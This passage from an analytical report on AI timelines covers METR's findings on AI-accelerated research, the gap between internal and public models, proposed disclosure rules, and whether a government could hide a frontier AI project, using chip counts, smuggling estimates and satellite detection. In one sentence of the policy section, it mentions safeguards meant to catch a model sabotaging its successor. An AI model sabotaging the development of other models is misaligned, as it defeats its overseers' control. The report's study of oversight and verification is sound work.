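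METR's findings surprised several well-informed people, which makes it less likely that the findings came from wishful thinking. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

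Other forecasters have also changed their timelines, though their forecasts differ. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo sees more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

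If the new forecasts are right, the spending slowdown that analysts expect from 2028 would come too late to delay a Superhuman AI Researcher. Investment could still affect the date for more than a decade if Erdil is right.

### Twelve-minute tasks at OpenAI and Google

The strongest evidence against the new forecasts also comes from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. An estimate for 1 September, converted from index scores into METR time horizons, implies that the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

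Part of that difference comes from comparing the best model with others. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios are lower but still very large, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. He thinks this is because benchmark designers choose tasks that a computer can grade, whereas real research is messier.

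Some of the gap could come from tasks that no AI or person could complete. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any length. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't properly test the second possibility because Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

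An AI with a short time horizon on real work can still speed that work up a lot. A researcher who can hand over a hundred short tasks a day may get much more done, even if the AI needs help with anything longer. Naam's figures therefore don't contradict METR's finding that Anthropic is making faster progress, especially since METR limited its claim to well-specified tasks.

These results are a better objection to the forecast for 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to choose research directions, notice when a result is misleading and keep a project going for months. If AI still fails at many ordinary tasks that take a person half an hour, it may have much further to go than benchmark trends suggest. Slow growth over four months at one company is limited evidence, but it comes from the kind of work the forecast is about, so it is a good reason to put more probability on 2028 and later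 than Lifland and colleagues do, while still taking 2027 seriously.

More months of data from OpenAI and Google would help settle the matter. If their internal time horizons start doubling as fast as METR's, Naam's objection will be much less convincing. If those horizons stay under an hour through mid-2027 while benchmark scores keep rising, the case for a Superhuman AI Researcher that year will look weak.

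### Rules that would narrow the gap

California's SB 53 already requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks of models they use internally. These reports give officials some information about unreleased systems, but three months is longer than Anthropic's average lead in 2026. A company could train a model, use it for research and replace it between two reports.

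Kokotajlo has proposed that companies publish their best internal benchmark scores once their models reach an agreed level. He also proposes that they give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, publish their arguments that these models are safe, and let employees criticise those arguments freely. Naam wants Anthropic and others to publish the kind of data on real work that OpenAI publishes. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's report.

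Companies could remove most of forecasters' uncertainty about the gap by publishing just scores and dates. METR's chart already showed both for a few Anthropic models without giving anyone access to the models. A regular version covering every leading developer would show whether internal progress was speeding up and whether the gap was growing. Publishing how the models were trained would help forecasters more, but it would also help rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for the redactions.

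Other proposals would restrict what companies do with unreleased models. Amodei has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to make the model available to the public for at least 90 days first. Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research, but does not specify a wait.

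Under Amodei's rule, a company could wait 90 days and then use a model for research without ever releasing it, so the gap could keep growing. Under Patel's rule, a company could still train a better model and keep it secret, but could not use it to speed up its own research until the public had access to it. Patel would allow time for safeguards before release, and would let companies make the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research.

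A 90-day wait would also slow progress. If models improve by 29 points a year, the AI systems helping with research would be about 7 points behind the newest model. While humans still lead the research, this would mostly be a one-time setback, because they could keep working with older models during the wait. Progress would slow much more if each generation of AI did most of the work of building the next. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 within about three months of one another, but three models that each depended on the one before would need at least six months of waiting between them.

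The employees who spoke to Mills raise a problem for Patel's rule, since under it a model too dangerous to release could never help build a successor. Patel thinks this is right, because a company that cannot trust its safeguards to stop a member of the public from building a weapon should not trust them to catch a model sabotaging the next one. But a model can be dangerous in the hands of criminals and still be safe for a small, closely watched group of researchers to use.

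A rule that applied only in the United States could also reduce American companies' lead. Kokotajlo doubts that secrecy protects that lead very well, because he expects China's government to learn about the most important projects through spying. He compares these projects to the Manhattan Project, which hid its work on the first atomic bombs from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

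## Could a government be running a secret frontier project?

A government could be running a secret frontier project, but probably not one that is ahead of the known companies. Governments have kept technical leads secret for up to sixteen years, but the longest was in cryptography, where a few mathematicians could get ahead of everyone else at little cost. Frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips, and companies employ most of the people who know how to use them. Public evidence also suggests that the American and Chinese governments rely on commercial models. If a government controls the first transformative AI, it will more likely have taken charge of a known company than secretly built a better system from scratch.

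### Four secret programmes

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. The American public learned of it in August 1945, three years after the army took charge, when an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence had known for most of that time. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets details of the bomb's design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test.

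Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, guessed that the project existed without help from spies. Early in 1942 he looked through foreign journals for reactions to his work on nuclear fission and found that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet bomb programme. American physicists had agreed to withhold their papers to keep their results from Germany, but anyone who knew the field well enough to notice the missing papers could suspect secret work.

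Cryptographers have kept secrets for longer. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis argued in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea, now called public-key cryptography, in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ didn't reveal its work until 1997, but its lead had lasted four to six years, and the agency had made little use of it.

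An even longer lead concerned differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and comparing the results. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American cipher from the 1970s, resisted the attack much better than a randomly designed version would have, which suggested that its designers had known about it. According to an article in SolarSPELL, a digital library, IBM researchers had found the attack in 1974, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked them to keep it secret. Coppersmith's 1994 paper, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, confirmed that IBM's team had built in safeguards from the beginning. These safeguards mean that an attacker has to obtain encrypted versions of more than a thousand terabytes of text they chose.

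China has provided a recent example. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former engineers from the Dutch company ASML built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which is used to make the most advanced chips. Recruits received identity cards in false names, and some found former colleagues there who were also using aliases. The wider effort involved thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. The team completed the prototype in early 2025. ASML's chief executive later said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, and that December people with knowledge of the project told Reuters about it.

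| Secret achievement | Lead over outsiders | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, 1945 | 4 years over the Soviet Union | Soviet spies reported on it during the war, and the US announced it after Hiroshima |
| Practical public-key cryptography at GCHQ, 1973 | 4 years | GCHQ disclosed it in 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM, 1974 | 16 years | The design of DES aroused suspicion, and Coppersmith confirmed it in 1994 |
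| Chinese EUV prototype, 2025 | None: 24 years behind ASML's first prototype | Insiders told Reuters within a year |

The Chinese project is a reason to distrust outsiders' estimates, since experts who knew the technology well were years too pessimistic about China's progress. But the project was an attempt to catch up, and its engineers could copy existing machines. The prototype had not yet made a working chip when the story came out. The government was aiming for one by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

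These examples also leave out secrets that nobody has discovered, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments succeed in keeping secrets. But they show that a secret can last for decades if only a small group needs to know it.

### Talent, equipment and money

In the 1970s, intelligence agencies had far more money for cryptography than universities did, and could hire many of the best people before anyone else. Governments have no such advantage in AI, because companies offer the best-known researchers high pay and more chips than any government laboratory can. If several hundred of those researchers left for jobs they couldn't discuss, their colleagues would probably notice.

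ASML's experience makes that argument less certain. European privacy laws limit how far the company can track former employees, and the Shenzhen project sought out Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired and so had fewer professional ties. A hidden AI project could recruit in the same way, from people who have left the industry or never became well known. This would be harder than it was for the chip project, because large language models are new and few of the people who know how to train the best ones have retired. AI systems that can do research would make the shortage of people matter less.

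Equipment is a bigger problem. Cocks needed little more than pencil and paper, but AI researchers often have to test an idea on thousands of chips to learn whether it works at scale. The Manhattan Project also needed enormous factories, but they made uranium and plutonium that hardly anyone else wanted. A hidden AI project would have to compete for chips with companies that are already short of them, and outsiders can estimate how many chips the few manufacturers sell.

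The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. Spending that much on a secret AI project would more than double American intelligence spending, which was a little over $100 billion in 2024. A smaller project might be enough. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply total costs of about $70 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. A secret developer could spend less because it would have no customers to serve, but taxpayers would have to cover all of its costs because it would have no revenue.

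A secret project has an advantage over other researchers because it can read what they publish without revealing its own work. Suppose that public research makes algorithms three times as efficient each year, and that a small secret team adds improvements worth another 10% a year. After five years, the team's algorithms would be 1.6 times as efficient as the public ones, which would put it about five months ahead. Its lead would be shorter if other researchers found some of the same improvements.

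AI companies have reduced this advantage by publishing less of their best work. A government that reads only public papers now starts some way behind the known frontier. It can also download open models, ask companies for access or steal their secrets. Commercial secrecy would also make it harder to detect a secret project as Flyorov did, by noticing that researchers had stopped publishing, because a researcher who stops publishing has often just joined a company.

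Could a government make up for a shortage of chips with a brilliant secret idea, as GCHQ and IBM might have done in their field? A project with a tenth of the leading company's computing power would need algorithms ten times as efficient to draw level. If companies improve theirs threefold a year, that amounts to a lead of

ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

in algorithms alone. Sixteen years of secrecy about differential cryptanalysis makes two years sound modest. But very few people outside government were looking for such attacks in 1974, whereas thousands of researchers with large computing budgets are now looking for better ways to train AI. Governments are more likely to be ahead in narrow uses, such as a model that an intelligence agency has adapted to break into computer networks, than in the general abilities that would make AI transformative.

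### How often does the US government take the lead?

Past innovations give a starting estimate of how often the US government controls an important technology when it first appears. In one set of 27.5 cases between 1886 and 2023 (some count only in part), the government controlled 7.7, or 28%. Control means being able to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology. The share was 35% during wars and the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for projects costing at least $1 billion in today's money and 24% for cheaper ones. Adjusting for AI's high cost or for tension between the United States and China raises the estimate only slightly, to around 30%.

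With so few cases, those differences could be due to chance, and the 95% interval around the 28% runs from roughly 15% to 47%. The classifications are also open to dispute. Aeroplanes count as a private invention because the Wright brothers worked for themselves, even though the government later directed much of the industry. If language models are like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, companies have already invented the technology, but a government could still take charge of its later development.

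*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy used similar data to make a forecast. They considered the first AI system that makes leading research teams' work on algorithms ten times as fast. In principle, one could test for this speedup by checking whether a team does as well in one week with the system as comparable teams do in ten weeks without it. Assuming the first such system appeared in the United States by the end of 2035, the participants gave an average probability of 34% that a government-led project would build and acquire it, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%.

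A project counted as "government-led" only if the government decided when development started and stopped, and received the finished model to use as it wished. A law requiring a company to hand over a copy afterwards would not be enough. The participants also estimated the chances of five kinds of project. The last column of the table adds a judgement about secrecy, which the workshop did not forecast.

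| Kind of government-led project | Probability | Would outsiders already know the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | Very probably |
| One private contractor | 9% | Very probably |
| One government laboratory throughout | 4% | Possibly not |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% | Yes |
| Company forced by law to build it | 3% | Yes |

Most of the 34% therefore involves developers whose existence is already public. A consortium could be entirely governmental, but participants expected it to draw on expertise from across the private sector. Only the 4% for a single government laboratory resembles a hidden project built from scratch, and that figure includes cases where the government creates the laboratory by taking over a company before the final project begins. Four participants noted that government laboratories were far behind companies in computing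 power and especially talent.

Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a successful government-led project. Multiplying this by 34% gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control. Such a project might well hide its results, but its existence would be harder to hide, particularly if it employed a company whose products millions of people use.

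Historical data had suggested a higher figure than the participants forecast. The US government led 40% of the general-purpose technologies in the workshop's data, 57% of technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, and 78% of megaprojects, but only 23% of important AI systems. Weighting every category equally gave 59%. These shares are higher than the 28% above partly because the workshop left out innovations it classed as international, such as nanotechnology and the standard model of particle physics. Leaving these out makes sense for a question about AI first developed in the United States, but it doesn't make the data much more reliable, since the interval around the 59% ran from 21% to 88%.

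The discussion changed few minds. Participants' first estimates explained 90% of the variation in their final ones. Metaculus forecasters, whom the report also cites, gave only a 13% chance to a government project developing transformative AI, although they were answering a somewhat different question.

Events in 2026 are a reason to go below 34%. Four participants had argued that the government would be too slow if AI advanced quickly. METR has since found progress speeding up at Anthropic, and no government-led project is publicly under way. The Manhattan Project began three years after Einstein signed his August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. A similar delay after a warning today would last well beyond 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. A crisis with China could speed up the decision, but the government still couldn't set up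 a new laboratory with its own staff and chips in a few months.

### How far ahead could a national project get?

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025, for Epoch AI) calculates how large a training run an American national project could carry out by the end of 2027. It assumes that the government would pool the private sector's AI resources and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Apollo's peak share was 0.8%, which would be $244 billion a year today.

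If the project spends $244 billion a year for three years and 80% of the money goes on hardware, with each dollar buying 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before, it ends up with as much hardware as $779 billion would have bought at the start. An H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10^10 calculations per second for each dollar of its price. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and uses 40% of the chips' capacity. It also uses less precise numbers, which doubles the speed. The result is

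7.79 × 10^11 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales to American companies and assumed that one project got most of the chips. That project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP lies between this result and their first one. It is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest known model at the time.

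On the existing trend of fourfold growth a year, the largest training run would grow from Grok 3's 4 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 to about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. The national project's run would be about 16 times as large, equal to two more years of growth at that rate.

Electricity supply would not prevent the US government from running a secret frontier project. The project would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average, but the United States already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first and requisition resources.

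A two-year lead in training compute could produce a shorter lead in capability. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the 16-fold increase would put the project's capability about one year ahead if it used the additional chips for a larger training run but not for experiments.

Berg and Ho list several other reasons for doubt. Developers usually scale up in stages, testing as they go, and a jump of nearly three orders of magnitude would leave little time for these steps. Large purchases would raise chip prices. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to start the project but could also cut off the chip supply. Berg and Ho don't predict that a national project will happen, and they leave open how secret it would be.

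As of December 2026, the calculation needs revision. The largest cloud companies are putting roughly $580 billion into AI this year, if about three-quarters of their capital spending goes to it. An Apollo-sized budget is less than half of that, so the government could no longer dominate through spending alone. The calculation also assumes three years of purchases, which would have had to start by 2025. A project that started in January 2027 and bought a full year's worth of chips at once would get 42% of the hardware in the original calculation, enough for about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about four times the trend value for the end of 2027, a lead of one year instead of two. Even this is optimistic, because manufacturers have already promised most of their output to other customers.

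Taking over existing chips would be quicker than buying new ones. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's AI computing power would give the largest project four or five times as much, even without more money, which would bring progress forward by about a year. But this would be one of the hardest kinds of national project to keep secret, because customers would notice within hours if the government requisitioned the chips that run popular AI services.

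### The evidence in the United States

The leaders of the original Manhattan Project tried to keep even its name out of the newspapers, but American officials have talked openly about a national AI project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that a congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

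The largest programme to come out of this enthusiasm is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects in July from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. Universities lead 168 of them and companies lead 19. The White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, an amount the four largest cloud companies spend on capital investment every two and a half days. The programme has little to do with training a better general model.

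The government has also considered owning part of the industry. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that in June 2026 Trump spoke favourably about a public partnership with AI companies, saying "It would be a beautiful thing." Owning shares would not by itself let the government decide when a company trains a model, so it would not meet the workshop's definition of a government-led project, but it would make it easier to take control later.

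None of this rules out a classified programme alongside the public ones. During the Second World War, the US government expanded conventional bomb production while secretly building an atomic bomb. But officials who already had a better model than the companies would have less reason to debate how to get a stake in those companies, or to give frontier developers a deadline for hiring safety auditors, as the White House did this autumn. This argument is somewhat weaker because the people making AI policy might not know about a secret project.

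Because private companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, the government's past lead in most advanced technology is now a much weaker reason to believe it has something better. Some people still make that assumption, which was reasonable in 1960, when the armed forces often had the best computers and aircraft years before anyone else. Government agencies may well have early access to companies' models, or versions with fewer restrictions, but those models belong to the known frontier, so the internal-public gap already covers them.

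The government could also take over a leading developer, say in 2027, classify its research and let it keep selling older models. Outsiders would know that the project existed but would lose most of their information about its progress. Forecasters could still estimate its resources from what the company had before the takeover, which would be far easier than estimating the resources of a laboratory they had never heard of.

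### The evidence in China

China's government has said less about its intentions, and observers disagree about them. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that artificial general intelligence is a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. But Lohn (2026), in his testimony to Congress's US-China commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, thinks American companies want the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China wants its cheap, freely available models to reach as many users as possible.

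Both could be partly right, since a government can want general intelligence eventually without trying to build it first. The best-known state-backed effort, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, fits that description. The city and the science ministry support it, and its head, Zhu Songchun, has compared its importance to that of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. But CSET found that the institute had chosen not to pursue very large language models. It draws on brain research to study how AI might learn from small amounts of data. If that approach succeeded, it would need fewer chips and be much easier to hide, but it has not yet produced anything that rivals the leading language models.

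China's armed forces appear to use the same models as everyone else. A US congressional report found that they had sought servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had also repeatedly visited the AI company Zhipu, most recently in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that researchers had trained military systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

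If the military had its own frontier model, some of these researchers would presumably use that instead. The evidence is only moderate, because a secret project would not share its model with ordinary units or let them publish papers about it. It still counts against the military having a far more advanced model already in wide use.

China's chip purchases are another clue. Lohn notes that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted American chips. Yet the US commerce secretary said in April that China had bought none of the chips Washington had recently agreed to let it have. The Chinese government apparently preferred to support domestic manufacturers, even if that meant shortages. A state in a desperate secret race would have had good reason to buy the chips, though it might have feared hidden flaws or a sudden cutoff.

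A hidden Chinese project would have to be perhaps eight to ten months ahead of China's public models just to reach the known frontier. Lohn says that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind American ones. American companies' internal models are perhaps another two to four months further ahead than their public ones. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a lead of eight to ten months would take roughly two and a half to three times the computing power of China's leading developer.

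China could assemble that much computing power by pooling its companies' chips. In 2025 it had 15% of the world's AI computing power, compared with about three-quarters in the United States, according to an Epoch AI estimate in OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower*. But Chinese companies would then have fewer chips for their own research, so their public models should start to fall further behind. A project that used smuggled or uncounted chips could avoid leaving this sign.

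Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that China could hide such a project at Beijing Military City. The high-security complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Its official purpose would explain the guards, and a nearby lake could cool a data centre and partly disguise its heat. Webster acknowledges that a preliminary search found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would try to conceal any that existed.

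That is true, but it means that finding nothing at the site would barely weaken his idea. The size of the complex is also only weak evidence for it. Meta's planned campus in Louisiana covers about 92 acres by Webster's figures, so China has plenty of places with enough room. Chips and power are much scarcer than land, and he offers no evidence of either. His argument is a reason to watch the site, but only a very small reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

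Theft would be the quickest way for any government to reach the frontier in secret. Lohn points out that China had a new motive to steal Anthropic's Mythos while the company kept it from the public, since there was no other way to find out what the model could do. A government that stole the finished model could skip the training run and would need only enough chips to use it. At first, it would be no more advanced than Anthropic. To get ahead, it would have to use the model to develop a better one, which would again take large numbers of chips.

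## How large a computing programme could stay hidden?

A hidden project probably has no more than a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what OpenAI is likely to be using for research and training at the end of 2026. That shortfall in computing power alone would put it roughly one to two years behind. Counts of the world's chips don't rule out a much larger project. The main argument against one is evidence that the unaccounted-for chips are spread among many buyers.

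### Counting the chips

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist and subtract those whose owners they know. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this with Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

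These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is smaller, because many newer chips are faster than an H100.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the missing million as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is a judgement and could be too high or too low. Some of the missing chips may have owners who are unidentified but not secret, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has no complete breakdown of the customers it classes as "Other". Some chips may also have been waiting for installation. If chips take three months to go into service, only about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025.

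On the other hand, Epoch AI infers who owns Nvidia's chips from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending rather than tracking individual chips. If the 15.7 million is 5% too high, another 800,000 chips have no known owner. The data also cover only five suppliers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently hide a factory capable of making frontier AI chips, so secret production is unlikely to have added many more.

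A government may be able to trace chips that the public can't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) argues that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels. Inspectors with access to sales records might therefore find a secret American project quickly, while a forecaster using Epoch AI's totals would see only some chips listed under "Other".

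### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten say that data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, can be reliably detected in satellite images. Their claim is based on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for finding data centres in such images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. This shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than published research has.

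Detection quickly becomes harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly because there are many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

These findings apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders couldn't rule out that a state was deliberately hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They are very unsure of this range because few people have studied the question.

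Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres, which combines satellite images with permits and company documents, covers sites that hold only 15% of the world's AI chips. Most of the rest are in places that Epoch AI hasn't tried to catalogue, because the catalogue includes only large, visible sites. Outsiders therefore know the owners of far more chips than they can place in a particular building. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing.

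Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide a site of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. A hidden project could have more than one site, so it could be larger than the largest site that could escape notice. The supply of chips and the number of people who would have to keep quiet set firmer limits on its size. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a very widely scattered network would probably need many accomplices.

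OpenAI's data centres draw about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a project with all of the million missing H100-equivalents would need about 1.1 gigawatts, slightly more than a typical nuclear reactor produces.

### Chips smuggled to China

The best-documented supply of chips outside the official totals is the illegal trade with China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. A project with all 660,000 would have had slightly more computing power than SpaceX's AI division, which Epoch AI ranks fifth among the leading American developers.

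Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the missing or diverted chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nine-tenths of them from two cases. It then adjusted this figure down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little direct evidence. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, the total would be about 350,000 if they covered 80% of the smuggling and 2.8 million if they covered only 10%. After applying its discounts, Epoch AI got a median of 530,000.

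The other method started from the Chinese market. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for chips that buyers had arranged to import themselves, which gave a median of 700,000.

The two results are similar, but both ranges are wide. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from each, which made the final range narrower than either. The narrower range is reasonable if the two methods have unrelated errors, but the true uncertainty is greater if they share an error, such as a wrong assumption about which chip models smugglers prefer. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's range. But that estimate and Epoch AI's drew on the same earlier model of the Chinese market, so their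 agreement is only weak confirmation.

Adding the smuggled chips to the missing million could count many of them twice. Epoch AI describes the alleged diversions as about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal supply of roughly 1.1 to 1.2 million. That matches the 1.12 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, so the smuggled chips are probably among the 3.36 million with other owners and may make up much of the missing million.

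### Why smuggled chips are not one secret project

Most of the evidence suggests that the buyers are numerous and fairly small. Epoch AI cites reporters who found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. One seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Even in the largest alleged diversion, prosecutors say the servers reached China through a network of brokers.

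In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) found the same pattern in government and trade records. Over about six months, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Kondi also identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, an average of about $270,000 each. These records almost certainly understate the trade, and they are more likely to include a university's purchase than a secret laboratory's. They show that ordinary buyers take part, but not what share of the chips those buyers get.

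Plans to use restricted chips are sometimes public. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai authorised 39 data centres that were to use chips the United States doesn't allow China to buy. About 80,500 of the chips were meant for a single state-owned site. If the state can plan to gather that many restricted chips at a public site, it could presumably gather a similar number for a secret one.

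If a hidden project had obtained a quarter of the smuggled chips, it would have had 165,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The quarter is a guess, and a fairly generous one given how many buyers there seem to be.

### A diversion planned in advance

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* is built around the group's proposed deal between the United States and China, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Such a deal would give each country a reason to keep some chips back, so the group estimated how much computing power China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. If China prepared carefully and began a year before the deal, the group's 80% interval was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power.

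In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, a secret project has about 500,000. Everyone else together uses about half of the world's total for AI research, or 200 times as much as the secret project, so the group expects the project to progress slowly.

The estimate assumes a hypothetical treaty, with the American government competently enforcing its side and watching for diverted chips. Without those controls, diverting chips might be easier, but China would also have less reason to hide them. The range also covers only the period up to the start of the deal, so it leaves out the chance of later discovery. The group thinks a project of 500,000 would very likely be detected, though its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

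Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world's stock should reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Applying the AI Futures Project's percentages to that stock gives a rough range of 50,000 to 700,000, which includes both the 165,000 above and Epoch AI's median for all smuggled chips.

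### Compared with a leading company

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI's total had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, which it thought would mean roughly another fourfold rise in computing power. For OpenAI, that would be about 7 million H100-equivalents.

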